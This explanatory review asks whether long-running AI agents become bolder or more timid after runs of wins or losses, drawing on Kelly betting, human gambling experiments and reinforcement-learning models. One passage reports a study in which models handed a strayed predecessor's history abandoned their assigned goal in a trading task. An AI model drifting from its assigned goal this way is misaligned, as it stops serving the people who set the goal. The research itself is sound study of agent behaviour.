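# Do AI agents become bolder or more timid after a run of wins or losses?

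## What counts as a drift in risk appetite?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. The model picks an action, such as searching a database or placing an order. A program carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model uses to pick its next action. Some agents now work on one job for days or months and build up a record of successes and failures. Psychologists and economists have long studied how such a record changes the risks that people take. This section asks whether a run of wins or losses makes an agent bolder or more timid than the results justify.

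Before we can call a change in an agent's behaviour a drift in risk appetite, we have to rule out good reasons for the change. For example, an agent that wins ten trades in a row may have learned something true about the market, in which case it ought to bet more.

### How past results reach a new decision

Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. When a part runs low, the agent collects quotes and picks a supplier. After a manager approves the cost, the agent sends the order and tracks the delivery. One order can take weeks, and the agent spends most of that time waiting. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the same pattern. The agent sleeps most of the time. When an event wakes it, it does a stretch of work called a run, saves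 information about what happened, and goes back to sleep.

The model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally don't change as an agent wins or loses. *Memento-Skills* (2026) points out that all adaptation then has to come through the context, the text a model has before it when it chooses, including the record of its earlier actions and results. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) lists what builds up there: tool results, user messages and the model's own reasoning. Contexts have a maximum length, so long jobs need some way of carrying the record forward. Anthropic describes two: a summary that replaces the full text, and files that a later session can read. A lesson is a note that an agent writes to memory after one run and reads before a later one.

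These channels are enough to change what an agent does. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a customer-service agent 97 banking tasks, four times each. After every attempt, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded or failed, and wrote itself a rule from that result. With the model Mistral Large, the success rate per attempt rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory, though the weights never changed. The agent learned about banking procedures, which is the intended use of memory. But if a record of successes and failures can carry knowledge into the next decision, it might also change the agent's appetite for risk.

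### Putting a number on risk appetite

Risk appetite is how much uncertainty an agent accepts for a given expected gain, with its beliefs about the odds held fixed. The usual measure is the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed amount an agent values as much as a given gamble. For example, a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing pays 10 tokens on average. An agent that values this gamble at 10 guaranteed tokens is risk neutral. An agent that values it at 7.5 is risk averse, since it would give up 2.5 tokens of expected gain to avoid the uncertainty. An agent that values it at 12 is risk seeking.

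Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave language models exactly this gamble in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They offered sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, asked each question 50 times, and looked for the point where a model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29, and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which they count as perfect risk neutrality. Because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens, a model that gambles against 9 and accepts 10 has a switching point of about 9.5. They attribute the rise across models to newer ones increasingly just calculating the expected value.

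The neutrality of recent models can weaken as the stakes rise. The same team restated the choice in dollars and raised the expected value of the gamble from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the expected value at $10 and 24% at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10 but gave up roughly 8% at $10 million. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. This makes drift harder to identify, because an agent on a winning run often plays for increasingly large sums. It could turn cautious because of the size of the sums, even if winning itself has no effect.

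Noise also makes drift harder to identify. When Mikaelson and colleagues repeated an identical prompt, Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of about 0.3 tokens. It moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared in one prompt or in separate prompts. A shift of half a token after a few losses would therefore be very weak evidence of drift in Opus 5, but strong evidence in Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose answers hardly moved.

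Risk appetite drift is a lasting change in risk appetite that past outcomes cause and that new information, changed wealth or changed instructions don't explain. A change in a single answer doesn't count as lasting, but a lasting change doesn't have to keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) deals with a different kind of drift, the slow loss of a user's original intent over a long conversation, and proposes a simple mathematical model in which the loss levels off. An agent's risk appetite could similarly settle at a somewhat bolder level.

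Goal drift is also separate from a drift in risk appetite, because an agent can keep its goal and still change how much it is willing to gamble for it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to their assigned goal for 30 steps of a simulated trading task, despite pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker model that had already strayed, with its history in their context, both strayed too. So the history in a model's context can make it abandon a goal it would otherwise keep.

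### Four reasons for a larger bet

Suppose an agent starts with $100 and stakes $10 on each of a series of even-money bets, where a win pays as much as a loss costs. After some wins it holds $200 and stakes $20. The bet has doubled in dollars, but the stake share, which is the bet divided by the current balance, is still 10%. The agent is betting in proportion to its balance, so its risk appetite has not drifted.

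If the agent stakes $40, the share has doubled to 20%, and proportional betting no longer explains it. The agent may have learned from its wins that the bet is more favourable than it had assumed. Or somebody may have changed its instructions. Mikaelson and colleagues found that, in some scenarios, one added line telling the model to maximise a particular quantity accounted for most of the shift in its choices. Who owns the money also matters. Kimi K3 switched to the sure amount 1.82 tokens earlier when the tokens belonged to a person than when they were its own. The $40 stake counts as a drift in risk appetite only if wealth, information and instructions cannot explain it.

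The effect of an agent's wealth, relative to what it stands to lose, can be more complicated than the simple proportion in the $20 example. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in poker games between language models, most models played less boldly as the experimenters raised the risk for the whole table. The models also adjusted to their own exposure, in different ways. An agent that plays more cautiously because it is short of chips is responding to its present position, and would do the same if it had started the game with that many chips and never lost a hand.

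Mistakes about the odds are also different from a drift in risk appetite. Hot-hand belief is the expectation that a run of successes will continue, and the gambler's fallacy is the expectation that a run of independent outcomes will reverse. Either can make an agent bet badly after a streak by distorting its estimate of the odds, even if its appetite for risk hasn't changed. Two other patterns known from people are closer to a change in appetite. The house-money effect is taking more risk with recent winnings than with one's original money, and loss chasing is raising the stake after a loss to win it back. Distinguishing bad estimates from changed appetites matters for the remedy, because telling an agent the true odds should help with the first but may do nothing for the second.

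### When a streak justifies a bigger stake

The standard answer to how much an agent should stake on repeated bets comes from Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Kelly imagined a gambler who receives useful but unreliable tips and can bet on them at even money. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected capital, but it leads to certain ruin if the gambler keeps betting. Ferguson, in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, works through a case with a two-thirds chance of winning and one bet a day for 20 days. A bettor who always stakes everything has an expected fortune of 315 times the starting sum but a 99.97% chance of ending with nothing.

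Kelly looked for the stake share that makes capital grow fastest over the long run. Call the share f and the chance of winning p. Each win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets the fraction of wins approaches p, so the average growth per bet, in logarithms, approaches

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p / (1 + f) = (1 − p) / (1 − f), and solving for f gives

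f = 2p − 1.

If the result is negative, the right stake is zero. In Ferguson's example the formula gives one third of the balance.

The rule assumes that the bettor knows p. When p is unknown, Ferguson shows that a bettor who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of the final balance should use the current best estimate of p instead. Browne and Whitt (1996), in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, derive the same kind of rule in a more general setting. The estimate depends on the wins and losses so far and on the bettor's earlier opinion, which a Beta distribution is a convenient way to express. Beta(a, b) is equivalent to starting with no opinion and then seeing a − 1 wins and b − 1 losses, and its average is a / (a + b).

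An agent that begins with Beta(1, 1) treats every win probability p as equally likely. After five straight wins, its belief is Beta(6, 1), its estimate of p is 6/7, and its Kelly stake is 2 × 6/7 − 1 = 5/7, or 71% of the balance. An agent that begins with Beta(50, 50) is already fairly sure that the bet is close to fair, so the same five wins take it only to Beta(55, 50), an estimate of 55/105, and a stake of about 5%. Both agents started at a stake of zero and follow the same rule with the same risk appetite. If the odds are known and the bets are independent, the streak should not change the share of the balance an agent stakes.

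Ferguson also gives an example in which a run does lower the odds of a repeat. The bettor knows how many red and black cards the deck holds, and the dealer doesn't put cards back. If the first five cards from a deck of 26 red and 26 black are all red, the next is more likely to be black. Expecting a reversal is correct here, though it would be a fallacy at the roulette wheel.

| What the agent knew at the start | Chance of the same result after five in a row | Kelly stake on the same result |
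|---|---|---|
| Nothing: Beta(1, 1) | 6/7 (86%) | 71% |
| Probably close to fair: Beta(50, 50) | 55/105 (52%) | 5% |
| Independent bets with a known 60% chance | 60% | 20%, as before |
| 26 red and 26 black cards, five reds already out | 21/47 (45%) | 0 (11% on black) |

So a large rise or fall in the stake after a streak is not by itself evidence of drift. For an agent that started from Beta(a, a), the Kelly stake is wins minus losses, divided by 2a plus the number of bets. One loss after the five wins takes the Beta(1, 1) agent from 71% to 50%, and an observer who saw only the stakes would think it had become more timid. After five straight losses from the start, the agent would correctly bet nothing.

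Researchers can't look up a language model's prior beliefs about the odds, so if they leave the odds vague, they can nearly always find a prior that makes the agent's behaviour look reasonable. The cleanest experiments on drift therefore state the odds outright, or at least ask the agent for its estimate before it bets.

### The same odds with a different appetite

Kelly's rule has a particular level of caution built into it. To describe other levels, economists often use constant relative risk aversion, which in words means that the share of a balance an agent will stake on a given bet doesn't depend on how big the balance is. The formula gives the value u of a balance x:

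u(x) = (x^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η), with u(x) = ln x when η = 1.

A higher η (eta) makes the agent more cautious. When η is negative, the agent seeks risk. At η = 0, it values every dollar equally and is risk neutral. At η = 1, it values money logarithmically, and its best stake is the Kelly stake.

An agent that goes from betting $10 out of $100 to betting $40 out of $200 may have changed its risk appetite or its estimate of the odds. Suppose it knows that its chance of winning is 60%. It should stake almost exactly 10% of its balance at η = 2 and 20% at η = 1, so the larger stake would reflect a real change in appetite, a halving of η. Now suppose instead that η was 1 all along and the odds were uncertain. A 10% stake fits an estimated 55% chance of winning, and a 20% stake fits an estimate of 60%, so the change would be ordinary learning. The bets are the same in both cases, so we can't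 distinguish drift from learning using the betting record alone.

Certainty equivalents need the same care because they change with the agent's balance. An agent with η = 1 values a 50% chance of 20 tokens at about 7.3 tokens when it already holds 10, and at about 9.5 when it holds 100. A tester who measured at those balances before and after a winning run would see the agent apparently move most of the way to risk neutrality, though η never changed. The tester can avoid this error by measuring at the same balance both times.

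A change in η itself can also be sensible. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 58 people in Copenhagen. Each person took part in two sessions, starting each with 1,000 points. In one session, abstract images added or removed fixed amounts, such as 309.5 points up or 49 points down. In the other, the images multiplied the balance, for instance by 1.184 or 0.649. After learning what the images did, participants made 160 choices between coin flips, each of which would apply one of two images. They received real money in proportion to their final points. If people want their wealth to grow as fast as possible over time, η should be 0 when changes add up and 1 when they compound. The group estimates were 0.10 and 1.06, and η was higher in the compounding session for all 58 participants.

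The study by Skjold and colleagues repeats, with a tighter design, an experiment on 18 people that Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) had objected to an early version of that experiment in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. They argued that compounding is hard to work out in one's head, so participants faced vaguer odds in the multiplying session, and people avoid vague odds. Skjold and colleagues showed the balance on screen throughout and found that participants learned the images equally well in both sessions. This weakens the objection but does not fully answer it, because knowing which image is better is easier than knowing where a long string of multiplications will end up.

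Skjold and colleagues found that differences in luck between the two sessions could not explain the change in η, which may be their most useful result for the question of drift. The participants had adapted to how money grows in each session rather than to whether they had been winning. Kelly illustrates the same idea with a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and won't let him reinvest his winnings. He should maximise the expected gain on each bet instead of using the growth rule. Likewise, an agent that reinvests its profits should bet differently from one whose owner empties the account every Friday. If the owner changes the arrangement halfway through, the agent's appetite should change too, and that wouldn't be drift in the sense used here.

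### The agents that are still running

Even when all of this is controlled for in each agent, a group of agents can show a pattern that none of its members has. The agents still running after a few months are disproportionately the ones that won, because agents that lose often run out of money or are switched off by their owners.

In Ferguson's gamble, winning can appear to make agents bolder even when no agent changes its strategy. Suppose 2,000 agents play, each with a two-thirds chance of winning every day. Half always stake their whole balance, and half always stake one third of it. The all-in agents drop out at their first loss, so after five days about 132 of them remain, all with five straight wins. All 1,000 cautious agents remain, and about 132 of them also have perfect records. Among the survivors, agents with a perfect record stake 67% of their balance on average, while agents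 with at least one loss stake 33%. This difference arises because the bold agents that lost are missing from the data.

In the same fleet, the stake share averaged over all running agents falls from 67% on the first day to 41% after the fifth. Someone watching that average would make the opposite mistake and conclude that experience makes agents timid.

Following each agent over time helps with this, since each agent's stake share in the example stays constant. It doesn't help with agents that went broke before anyone could see how they reacted to losing. An experimenter can avoid that gap with a history swap, which gives copies of one agent different records of wins and losses but the same task, balance and options, so the copy with the losing record still has money to bet.

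## What do winning and losing streaks do to people?

Researchers have long run experiments on people that come close to a history swap. They let some participants win and others lose, then offer everyone the same gamble. The results conflict. Winners were bolder in some experiments and more cautious in others, and the same was true of losers.

### House money and breaking even

The best-known result comes from Thaler and Johnson's *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990). In experiments with real money, they found that people took more risk after a gain, which they called the house-money effect. They suggested that winners think of their winnings as the casino's money, which hurts less to lose. After a loss, people mostly took less risk, unless the gamble offered a chance to win back everything they had lost, an exception called the break-even effect. This effect is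 narrower than loss chasing in general, because someone who is $30 down might still refuse a coin flip for $10, which is too little to recover the loss.

These effects don't follow from the simplest form of prospect theory, the standard psychological account of risky choice, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. Losses matter more than gains of the same size, and each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. So a person who has just won $100 and still counts it as a gain should be cautious, because winning another $100 would matter less than losing the first. A person who has lost $100 and still counts it as a loss should be willing to gamble. If people reset the reference point after every result, earlier wins and losses should make no difference.

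### When the account closes

*The Realization Effect* (Imas, 2016) offered a way to reconcile the studies of losses. When shares fall, the trader has a paper loss, which becomes a realized loss when he sells them. Imas found that people took more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one, a difference he called the realization effect.

The explanation relies on mental accounts. People sort money by where it came from or what it is for, and they judge the outcomes within one account together. Settling up closes the account, and the next gamble starts from zero. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, turned this into a simple model. Take a coin flip that wins $12 or loses $10, and a person who feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain:

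| State of the account | Value of winning $12 | Value of losing $10 | Average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, or just settled | +12 | −20 | −4 | Decline |
| $30 up, still open | +12 | −10 | +1 | Accept |
| $30 down, still open | +24 | −20 | +2 | Accept |

When the account is $30 up, losing the flip only shrinks a gain, so the loss doesn't count double. When it is $30 down, winning the flip shrinks a loss, so the win counts double too. The odds and the person's dislike of losses are the same in every row. The last row is the least certain because it assumes that a new loss hurts no more than usual when it follows an old one. If the new loss counted triple instead of double, the average would be −3 and the person would decline.

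Merkle and colleagues also repeated Imas's main experiment, with 203 people in Mannheim. Each received an envelope with €8 and could stake up to €2 on each of four throws of a die. One of the six numbers paid seven times the stake, and the other five lost it. After the third throw, one group settled up. Losers took the money they had lost out of their envelopes and handed it back, and winners collected their winnings. The other group only saw their totals on a screen.

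In Imas's original data, people with a paper loss raised their stakes by 23 cents for the last throw, while people with a realized loss cut theirs by 15 cents, a gap of 38 cents. Merkle and colleagues found a gap of 16 cents, which could be chance (p = 0.12). About three quarters of it came from people with realized losses cutting their stakes. People with paper losses hardly raised theirs, so the loss chasing did not replicate. When Merkle and colleagues pooled both datasets, the realization effect after losses was 24 cents and statistically strong.

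They found a realization effect for gains as well. Winners who had not yet collected their money raised their stakes, while those who had collected it cut theirs, a difference of 22 cents. Of the twelve people who were ahead by less than the €2 maximum stake, eleven staked no more than they had won, so they were playing only with the house's money.

But the effect depended on the kind of gamble. Merkle and colleagues tried two other lotteries on 304 more people, with the same average payoff. One paid 2.33 times the stake half the time, and the other paid 1.4 times the stake five times in six. In both, settling up made no detectable difference. They had predicted this, because lotteries with modest prizes, unlike long shots, often can't win back a whole loss with a small stake. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, also studied gambles with frequent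 small gains and occasional larger losses. She too found little difference between paper and realized outcomes, but her participants did take more risk after gains and less after losses. Many jobs that people give agents resemble these gambles more than Imas's die. An agent that orders parts, for example, will usually succeed and save a little, but will occasionally make an expensive mistake.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In *The effect of paper versus realized losses on subsequent risk-taking*, Meier, Flepp and colleagues used a casino's records and treated each visit as an open account. Merkle and colleagues list that work among the field studies in which people took more risk after a loss. They also cite two studies of futures traders. Traders who were ahead in the morning took less risk in the afternoon in one study and more in the other.

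### When good surroundings make people cautious

In most of these experiments, people who win a gamble also become richer, and they may feel lucky too. *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* (Schneider, Kauffman and Ranieri, 2016) separated winning from getting richer. Participants chose one gamble from each of several pairs. Every gamble had two equally likely outcomes, and the two in a pair had the same average payoff, but one had a wider spread, such as plus or minus $100 instead of plus or minus $50. How often a person chose the wider gamble is therefore a fairly direct measure of their risk appetite.

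Everyone made the same 18 choices three times, out of 72 choices in total. During the middle stretch, the experimenters mixed in 18 other pairs. In these pairs, one group saw only gains, such as $125 or $275, a second saw only losses, and a third saw some of each. All three groups got the better outcome of their chosen gamble about half the time, so no group won more often than the others.

In two experiments, with 82 and 102 usable participants, people became more cautious when good gambles were mixed in with the others. They chose the wide gamble 44% of the time at the start, 35% while the good gambles were mixed in, and 39% after these stopped. People who had bad gambles mixed in chose the wide gamble more often, going from 48% to 60% and then 61%. The changes outlasted the gambles that caused them, which makes this the closest human parallel to drift as defined here. The first experiment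 offered small prizes, a pen and a candy bar, which might have led people to protect a lead or gamble to recover one, but the second had no prizes and found the same pattern.

Participants in the second experiment also rated their luck. Those surrounded by gains felt mildly lucky, even though their chance of the better outcome was always 50%. They still took fewer risks, so feeling lucky evidently doesn't necessarily make people bold.

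The main weakness is that the money was hypothetical and a running balance stayed on the screen. By the end, the lucky group held around $3,800 on average and the unlucky group owed around $1,100, so the change in wealth could partly explain the result. Schneider and colleagues checked for this by comparing people within each group. In both groups, those with higher balances took more risk, the opposite of what we would expect if wealth explained the result. This is only moderately reassuring, because they made the comparison after the fact and a person's balance depends partly on how boldly they gambled.

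Schneider and colleagues suggest that people carry over an aim from the surrounding choices. When every option is a gain, people try to keep what they have, and when every option is a loss, they look for a way out. Some losers wrote that they had nothing left to lose. They took more risk even when no gamble could have brought them back to even, which doesn't fit the break-even effect. Schneider and colleagues also cite earlier surveys of more than 500 executives, who thought a firm should take fewer risks when things are going well.

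The two lines of work agree fairly well about open losses, apart from the failed replication of loss chasing, but contradict each other about open gains. The contradiction may arise because Merkle's winners were betting on a long shot, while Schneider's chose among even chances. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

### Beliefs about streaks

People may also bet more after a win because they believe in a hot hand. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985) tested this belief in basketball. They had 26 college players take up to 100 shots each, from a distance at which each player would hit about half. On average, players hit 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. Chance could easily explain the difference, so the researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion.

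Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, showed that this conclusion relied on the wrong comparison. Suppose you flip a fair coin three times and write down every flip that comes right after a head. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Three flips | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT or TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
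| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average share of heads across the six sequences with at least one recorded flip is 5/12, or about 42%. But four of the eight recorded flips are heads, as you would expect from a fair coin. The average is lower because it weights each sequence equally, so HHH, which contains two of those four heads, counts no more than THT, whose only recorded flip is a tail.

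The bias is larger for longer streaks. For a steady player who hits half of 100 shots, the expected difference between the hit rate after three hits and after three misses is −8 percentage points, not zero. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figures for this bias, the average difference rose from 3 percentage points to 13, and 19 of the 25 players shot better after hits. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA in 2015–16 made 12 percentage points more of his shots than the median shooter. So the hot hand is real in basketball, though players may still overestimate it.

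Researchers can easily make the same mistake with agents. If they calculate each agent's success rate after wins from a short log and then average those rates, agents with a constant chance of success will appear to do worse after winning. Pooling the results across agents before calculating the rate makes the bias smaller.

One person can hold both hot-hand belief and the gambler's fallacy, even though they look like opposites. *Biases in casino betting* (2006) explains that the gambler's fallacy is about the outcomes, while hot-hand belief is about the person. A gambler may think that tails is due after three heads, yet expect to guess right again after three correct guesses.

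How people expect a streak to develop also depends on what they think produced it. Ayton and Fischer (2004), as described in Xu's thesis on gambling, showed people runs of the same outcome. People who thought the run came from a random process expected it to reverse, while those who thought an algorithm had produced it expected it to continue. But this pattern doesn't always hold. Kong, Granic and colleagues (2019) found that lottery players can put a larger share of their bets on numbers that have recently won, even though the draws are independent and involve no skill.

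### How bettors make their own streaks

Bettors can also lengthen a streak through the bets they choose. Xu and Harvey (2014), in *Carry on winning*, analysed 565,915 sports bets that 776 people placed online in 2010. Bettors using pounds won 48% of the time overall, 57% after two straight wins and 76% after six. After six straight losses, they won 23% of the time.

The winners had moved to safer bets. The median bet offered a profit of £1.11 for each pound staked, compared with 15 pence after six straight wins and £6 after six straight losses. People who had at some point won six in a row earned no more per pound than everyone else, so they don't seem to have been better at choosing bets. Xu and Harvey concluded that the bettors believed in the gambler's fallacy: winners expected their luck to turn and chose safer bets, which made them more likely to win again. But winners might also have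 played safe to protect a good mood, as Xu's thesis acknowledges. Nobody asked these bettors what they thought their chances were, so the data can't show whether their expectations changed or their willingness to take risks did.

It isn't clear that winners took less risk overall. The median stake rose from £14 to about £20 after two wins and fell to £10 after two losses. Winners put more money on safer bets, perhaps just because they had more money. Without their balances, we can't work out what share of their money they staked.

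Demaree, Weaver and Juergensen objected in *A fallacious "Gambler's Fallacy"?* (2015) that people who always choose safe bets will have more winning streaks. Xu replied by comparing each bettor with themselves, and found that the same person chose safer odds as a winning streak grew. This answers part of the objection, but bettors might still go through safe phases, such as an afternoon of backing favourites, in which case the safe bets may have produced the streak. Xu also knew only when each bet paid out, not when it was placed, so some bettors may have placed their next bet before they knew the last result.

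An experiment in Xu's thesis avoids most of these problems. In it, 4,712 people played online roulette with play money and were randomly assigned to win or lose nine rounds in a row, whatever they bet on. Winners raised their stakes and losers lowered them, but the streak explained only about 3% of the variation in stakes, and winners had more to bet with. Winners and losers chose much the same odds, so the move to safer odds may be particular to sports betting or may come partly from selection. Horse-race bettors don't make that move either. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* reports that they took riskier bets after gains, mostly with money they had won, and safer ones after losses.

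### What to expect of an agent

The evidence on people doesn't support a general rule that winning makes them bolder or that losing makes them chase their losses. If AI agents react to their results as people do, whether they become bolder or more timid should depend on how the job works.

An agent's account is open if it trades from one running balance, and closed if its owner settles up every Friday and provides a fresh budget on Monday. The best-supported prediction is that an agent will be more cautious after a settled loss. In Mannheim, people who had settled a loss ended up more cautious than they began, staking 22 cents less on the last throw than on the first. It is plausible but less certain that an agent will take more risk after an open loss. After an open gain, some evidence suggests more risk and some suggests less.

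It also matters whether the agent sets its own stakes. People who can choose the amount tend to bet more money after winning, but they often have a larger balance by then. Huber (1994, 1996), whose investment experiments Schneider and colleagues describe, found that people staked a smaller share as their earnings grew and a larger share when their chance of winning was higher. An agent that can place only fixed-size orders would show its appetite for risk only in which options it picks. Schneider's participants picked more cautiously when things went well.

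Finally, an agent that credits its wins to skill will probably expect more wins and bet accordingly, while one that credits them to luck may expect a reversal, as many gamblers do. Neither change would be drift, because both come from the agent's estimate of the odds.

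## How does reward history shape risk-taking in reinforcement learning?

It is hard to tell from people's bets whether a streak changed their beliefs, mood or appetite for risk. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which programs learn through trial and error which actions earn the most reward, offers simpler cases. We can write down the whole rule a program follows, so we can calculate how a run of wins or losses will affect the program. Psychologists use some of the same equations to describe people and animals.

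### Learning from surprises

The basic rule is the Rescorla-Wagner update, which comes from a 1972 model in psychology. The learner keeps an estimate, Q, of what an option pays. After each reward r,

Q becomes Q + a(r − Q).

The prediction error, r − Q, is how far the reward r was above or below the estimate Q. The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to Q to get the new estimate.

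Suppose a learner with a learning rate of 0.2 is estimating the value of a gamble that pays +1 or −1 with equal chance. Its estimate starts at zero and rises to 0.2 after one win, 0.36 after two and 0.67 after five. If the learner picks the option with the highest estimate, after five wins it will choose the gamble over a sure 0.5. After five losses, the estimate would instead be −0.67, and the learner would accept a sure loss of 0.5 to avoid the gamble.

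Neither reaction lasts if the learner keeps playing. Each new result reduces the streak's remaining influence by a fifth, so about a tenth remains after ten more plays. From then on, the estimate fluctuates around the true average of zero.

This learner stores only Q, its estimate of each action's value, and doesn't separately estimate its chance of winning. We therefore can't isolate its risk preference by holding the estimated chance of winning fixed. But we can check whether it values a gamble differently from a sure reward with the same average.

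### Different rates for good and bad surprises

Now give the learner two learning rates, g for good surprises and b for bad ones. In the same gamble, a win raises the estimate by g(1 − Q) and a loss lowers it by b(1 + Q). Wins and losses are equally common, so the estimate stops drifting up or down when these are equal:

g(1 − Q) = b(1 + Q), which gives Q = (g − b) / (g + b).

With g = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the estimate's long-run average is 0.1/0.3, or +1/3, although the gamble pays zero on average. Swapping the rates gives −1/3. The estimate still moves around these levels with every result. With the original rates, an estimate that starts at zero averages about 0.27 after ten plays.

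Suppose a learner adjusts its estimate at rate g = 0.2 when a payoff is better than expected and b = 0.1 when it is worse. Its estimate of a sure payment settles at the amount paid, but it overvalues gambles, and the error grows with the spread of the payoffs. It overvalues an even chance of winning or losing 1 by about 0.33, and an even chance of winning or losing 10 by about 3.3. This makes it risk seeking. It will learn to value the ±1 gamble above zero if it wins more than a third of the time. With the rates swapped, it would have to win more than two thirds of the time.

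A learner that wins exactly half its bets still becomes bolder over its first dozen plays, so this boldness doesn't depend on luck. To see the change, we would have to compare an experienced copy of the agent with a fresh one, because two copies with equally lucky records would look equally bold.

Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, credit the two-rate method to Mihatsch and Neuneier, who called it risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. *DYT1 dystonia increases risk taking in humans*, a study of people with a movement disorder, uses the same rule with one learning rate and an asymmetry κ (kappa). The learner multiplies good surprises by 1 + κ and bad ones by 1 − κ, so the long-run value of the ±1 gamble equals κ.

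Niv and colleagues tested the idea on 16 people in a brain scanner. One slot machine always paid 20 cents, and another paid 40 cents or nothing with equal chance. Participants had to learn the payouts by playing. Someone with a learning rate of 0.2 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones would value the risky machine at about 27 cents, and someone with the rates swapped would value it at about 13. Mahajan and Seymour (2026) report in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* that the two-rate model explained people's choices best, and that people with higher rates for bad surprises avoided the risky machine more. But Niv and colleagues limited winning and losing runs to four at most, so the experiment provides little evidence about long streaks.

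Engineers can also build in caution directly. Mahajan and Seymour describe methods that subtract a penalty for variance from the expected reward. The designer sets the size of the penalty, and a lucky run doesn't change it. Because this approach also penalizes unexpectedly good results, other methods focus only on the worst outcomes.

### Giving up too early

The two-rate calculation assumes that the learner keeps playing. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that a learner that can stop may avoid an option after a bad result, just as someone burnt once by a stove may avoid it even when it is cold. They called this the hot-stove effect.

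Suppose a learner with a single learning rate of 0.2 can choose between the ±1 gamble and a sure zero, and plays as long as its estimate is not negative. Half of such learners lose their first bet, which lowers their estimate from 0 to −0.2, and they never play again. A win followed by a loss brings the estimate to −0.04, so three quarters have quit within two plays. The rest will quit eventually, because four straight losses are enough to make any estimate negative.

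The gamble in this example was fair, so learners that quit lose nothing on average. But even if they won 60% of the time, and so gained an average of 0.2 per play, 64% would quit within two plays. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains that learners discover when they have overestimated an option because they keep choosing it, but they avoid options they underestimate and so never correct the mistake. Denrell extends the argument to learners that choose a disappointing option less often without abandoning it.

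The hot-stove effect can outweigh optimistic learning rates. A learner with g = 0.2 and b = 0.1 also estimates the bet's value as below zero if it loses the first time. If it can then stop betting, it stays timid, even though it would have become bold if it had kept betting.

Slower learning makes an agent less likely to give up on a good option after a few early losses. Suppose a learner starts with an estimate of +0.5, counts each loss as −1, and gives up when its estimate falls below zero. At a learning rate of 0.2 it gives up after two straight losses, and at 0.05 it takes eight. Denrell and March point out that a slow learner also sticks longer with options that really are bad. Seeing what the rejected option would have returned solves the problem more directly. A trading agent can look up the price of a share it didn't buy, but an agent that drops a supplier after one late delivery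 won't see whether the next ones would have come on time.

Denrell and March offered their argument as an alternative to attributing caution to the character of a person or firm. A hot-stove learner looks risk averse because its estimate is wrong, having been based on too little evidence.

### Mood as momentum

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose how a run of luck could affect unrelated choices. They treat mood as a summary of recent surprises that changes how good the next reward seems. For example, if rain has made all the fruit trees in an area richer, an animal that learned about each tree separately would adjust slowly. But several good surprises in a row put the animal in a good mood, which makes the next fruit seem better than it is and raises the animal's expectations faster. This effect of mood also helps when one improvement predicts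 another, as in spring, but it misleads when there is no trend, as after a lucky run on a slot machine.

*Navigating Uncertainty* uses a version of the model in which the learner perceives a reward r as r × f^m, where m is its mood, between −1 and 1, and f is the strength of the mood's influence. If f is 1.2, a reward of 10 counts as about 11 at a mood of 0.5 and about 9 at −0.5.

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, looked for this effect in 56 people. Participants learned which slot machines paid 25 cents more often, then won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played new machines. At the end, they chose between earlier and later machines with similar odds. Among people prone to unstable moods, those who had won $7 preferred the later machines, and those who had lost $7 preferred the earlier ones. People with steadier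 moods showed no such preference.

The draw didn't change people's estimates of how often each machine paid, but it seems to have changed how much they valued a reward. That is closer to a change in appetite than to a mistake about the odds. Eldar and Niv did not offer people a choice between a safe and a risky machine. The effect on reported mood was also no longer statistically significant by the third game.

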